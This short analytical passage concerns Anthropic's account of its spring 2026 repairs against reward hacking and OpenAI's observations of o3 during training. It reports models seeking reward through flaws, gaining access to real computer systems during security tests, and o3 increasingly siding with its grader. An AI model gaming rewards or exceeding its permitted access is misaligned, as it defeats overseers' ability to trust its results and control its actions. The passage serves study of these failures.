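Anthropic believes that its repairs in the spring of 2026 are a major reason its released models are unlikely to seek reward in more dangerous ways. It also suspects that the flaws it missed contributed to the incidents in which its models gained access to real computer systems during security tests. In a later, more cautious assessment, Anthropic writes that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance. It found no single cause for the biased reasoning, and its checks before release hadn't warned it of misbehaviour this severe. These are Anthropic's judgements of its own work, but the admissions deserve more weight than the reassurances because it had less to gain from making them.

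Neither assessment claims that developers can eliminate reward hacking, and eliminating it would not show which policy a model had learned. In the part of o3's training that OpenAI examined, for example, successful reward hacking stayed very rare while the model increasingly sided with its grader.
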